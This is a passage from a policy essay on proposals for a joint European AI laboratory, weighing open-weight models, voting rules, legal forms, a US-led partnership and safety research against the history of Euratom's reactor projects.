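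Open-weight models are another advantage that reactor designers did not have. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable machines can run and modify the models. The best of them trail the frontier by months, and a joint laboratory could start from one instead of training everything itself. CFG was encouraged by DeepSeek, a Chinese company that produced strong models with relatively few resources. DeepSeek is limited evidence for a joint laboratory, because it did not have to satisfy several governments.

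Every company and national laboratory in Europe can use the same open models, which also weaken the case for paying for a joint model. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) calls the gap between the best systems and cheaper alternatives the "frontier premium". If the premium is small, governments can use open models and have little need for a frontier laboratory of their own. If it is large, they have more need for one, but open models give them less help in catching up. The premium could grow if leading companies learn to prevent distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one.

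Software is also much easier to sell than a reactor. A utility had to commit hundreds of millions of dollars to a plant it expected to use for decades, so no utility wanted to buy the first ORGEL reactor. A hospital can try an AI model on a small task and extend its use if it works. A joint laboratory could therefore gain users gradually, even with a model that was only partly successful.

Those users can leave just as easily when a better model appears. A ministry that tries an EFAI model for a month does not give the laboratory the years of guaranteed work that Ontario's orders gave CANDU. Some long-term commitments remain, because large users need data centres to run a model.

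The American order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models in June 2026 gave governments a reason to make such commitments. The United States later lifted the restriction, as Winter-Levy and his co-authors note, but a government might still pay for a weaker model that no foreign state could withdraw. That would support a European fallback, which would not have to be at the frontier.

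### Voting rules and legal forms

The best evidence for majority voting is JET, which its members built on schedule once none of them could block decisions alone. In an AI laboratory, the same rule would stop one government from holding up the budget until it got a data centre. It would not guarantee quick decisions, since the Euratom Commission, rather than any veto, caused many of ORGEL's delays.

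Majority voting also cannot force an outvoted member to keep contributing. Leicht expects the United States to try to break up a coalition by making offers to individual members, such as data-centre investment and an exemption from export controls for Britain. He suggests that members commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance and make these commitments hard to withdraw. JET's statutes did part of this by preventing the host from leaving and making other members wait five years before leaving.

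CFG wants to make the laboratory a joint undertaking under EU law, and hopes it could then act almost as quickly as a start-up. A similar form worked well for JET, but the legal form does not determine whether governments put their machines in one place. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing network, is already a joint undertaking, and CFG thinks EuroHPC's AI factories are too small for frontier work. Each factory can receive at most €400 million for compute, enough for about 5,000 advanced Nvidia chips at the time of the blueprint.

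A treaty could give a multinational AI laboratory more stability by sparing it the five-year renewals that damaged Euratom. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* presents CERN's founding convention as a proven model for large research projects. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence*, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, call for a public research centre with its own treaty and describe the EU's present initiatives as inadequate. But negotiating and ratifying a treaty would take time, so it suits research that will last decades but is a poor choice for a laboratory trying to catch up quickly.

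### A lead state or a ban on rivals

A lead state can provide an experienced team and settle disputes. EDF did this for Superphénix, where it held 51 per cent of the owning company. Its partners accepted this partly because RWE was to lead a second reactor in Germany. European governments could make a similar bargain over AI, with one country hosting the laboratory and another leading work on chips or robotics. But Germany never built the second reactor, and Dragon showed how much a project can suffer when its host changes its mind.

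Only an American lead would bring a team already at the frontier. One proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is a partnership between allied governments and companies under American leadership. In MacAskill's plan, the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and the other eight founders would together hold 15 per cent of the equity. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

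Half the data centres would be in the United States. To limit American control, all the founders would have access to shutdown switches for the data centres, and each would hold part of the encrypted model. These safeguards might prevent an American takeover, but they could not keep the project running if the United States left. Europe would give up some independence to get a better model, much as ORGEL's engineers accepted enriched fuel to get cheaper electricity.

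MacAskill would also ban members from training frontier models outside the project. Of all the remedies, this deals most directly with the rivalry that hurt ORGEL. Euratom planned a weaker restriction, asking the country hosting its main laboratory not to open a new national centre for five years, but its members never gave up their own reactor programmes.

A purely European ban would make little sense because it would stop Mistral and the German initiative while leaving the American companies free. If the leading countries and companies all joined, the project would be at the frontier by definition, however slowly it worked. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that one project well ahead of all others could slow down when safety required it and bring together experts who now work for competing companies. He would secure the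 chips and data centres first, then work on safety, and only then pool research on more capable models.

MacAskill worries that a monopoly on frontier AI could become bureaucratic or give a few people too much power. Euratom's record supports the first concern. Utilities could choose a competing reactor when ORGEL fell behind, but nobody could switch to a competitor if the only frontier AI project performed badly.

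### A goal other than the frontier

Some Europeans would rather bargain for access to American models than try to match them. Daan Juijn, the corresponding author of CFG's blueprint for a joint laboratory, later co-wrote Europe 2031, a fictional account of how Europe might lose influence over the next five years (described in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*). In June 2026 he said people who wanted Europe to build its own equivalent of Anthropic's best model underestimated the difficulty, according to mitk.am's *Եվրոպական արհեստական բանականության «B պլանի» առաջարկը* (2026).

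Juijn and his co-authors fear that public funding for frontier models would waste money and political support. They want Europe to build many more data centres with American companies, which would then have something to lose in a dispute. Dada would still support European attempts to reach the frontier, but wants a coalition of middle powers to negotiate access in case those attempts fail. She counts the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML among the coalition's strengths. Juijn is less confident about ASML, because the United States would not immediately feel the effects of a ban on its exports.

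A joint laboratory could also concentrate on work that every member can use, which is probably how Karlsruhe and Geel kept French support through Euratom's worst years. The Lisbon Council (2026) gives a more recent example. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, depended on a public database that the European Molecular Biology Laboratory had built over decades. Some members might complain about fair return, since European governments paid for the data and an American-owned company built the product. But the laboratory helped make AlphaFold possible without having to match the company's spending on AI.

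Safety research could serve members in the same way. A laboratory might develop better tests for dangerous behaviour or ways to understand how a model reaches its answers. French and German companies could both use the results, and publishing them would not take customers from either. CFG would reserve at least a quarter of its laboratory's resources for basic research of this kind, because the money might otherwise all go to quick applications.

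The laboratory could do much of this work on open-weight models, which let researchers examine and change the parameters directly. It would still need access to the newest systems to find out whether its methods worked on them. Anthropic, OpenAI and their competitors would decide whether to provide that access, and the American government could again order them to withdraw it.
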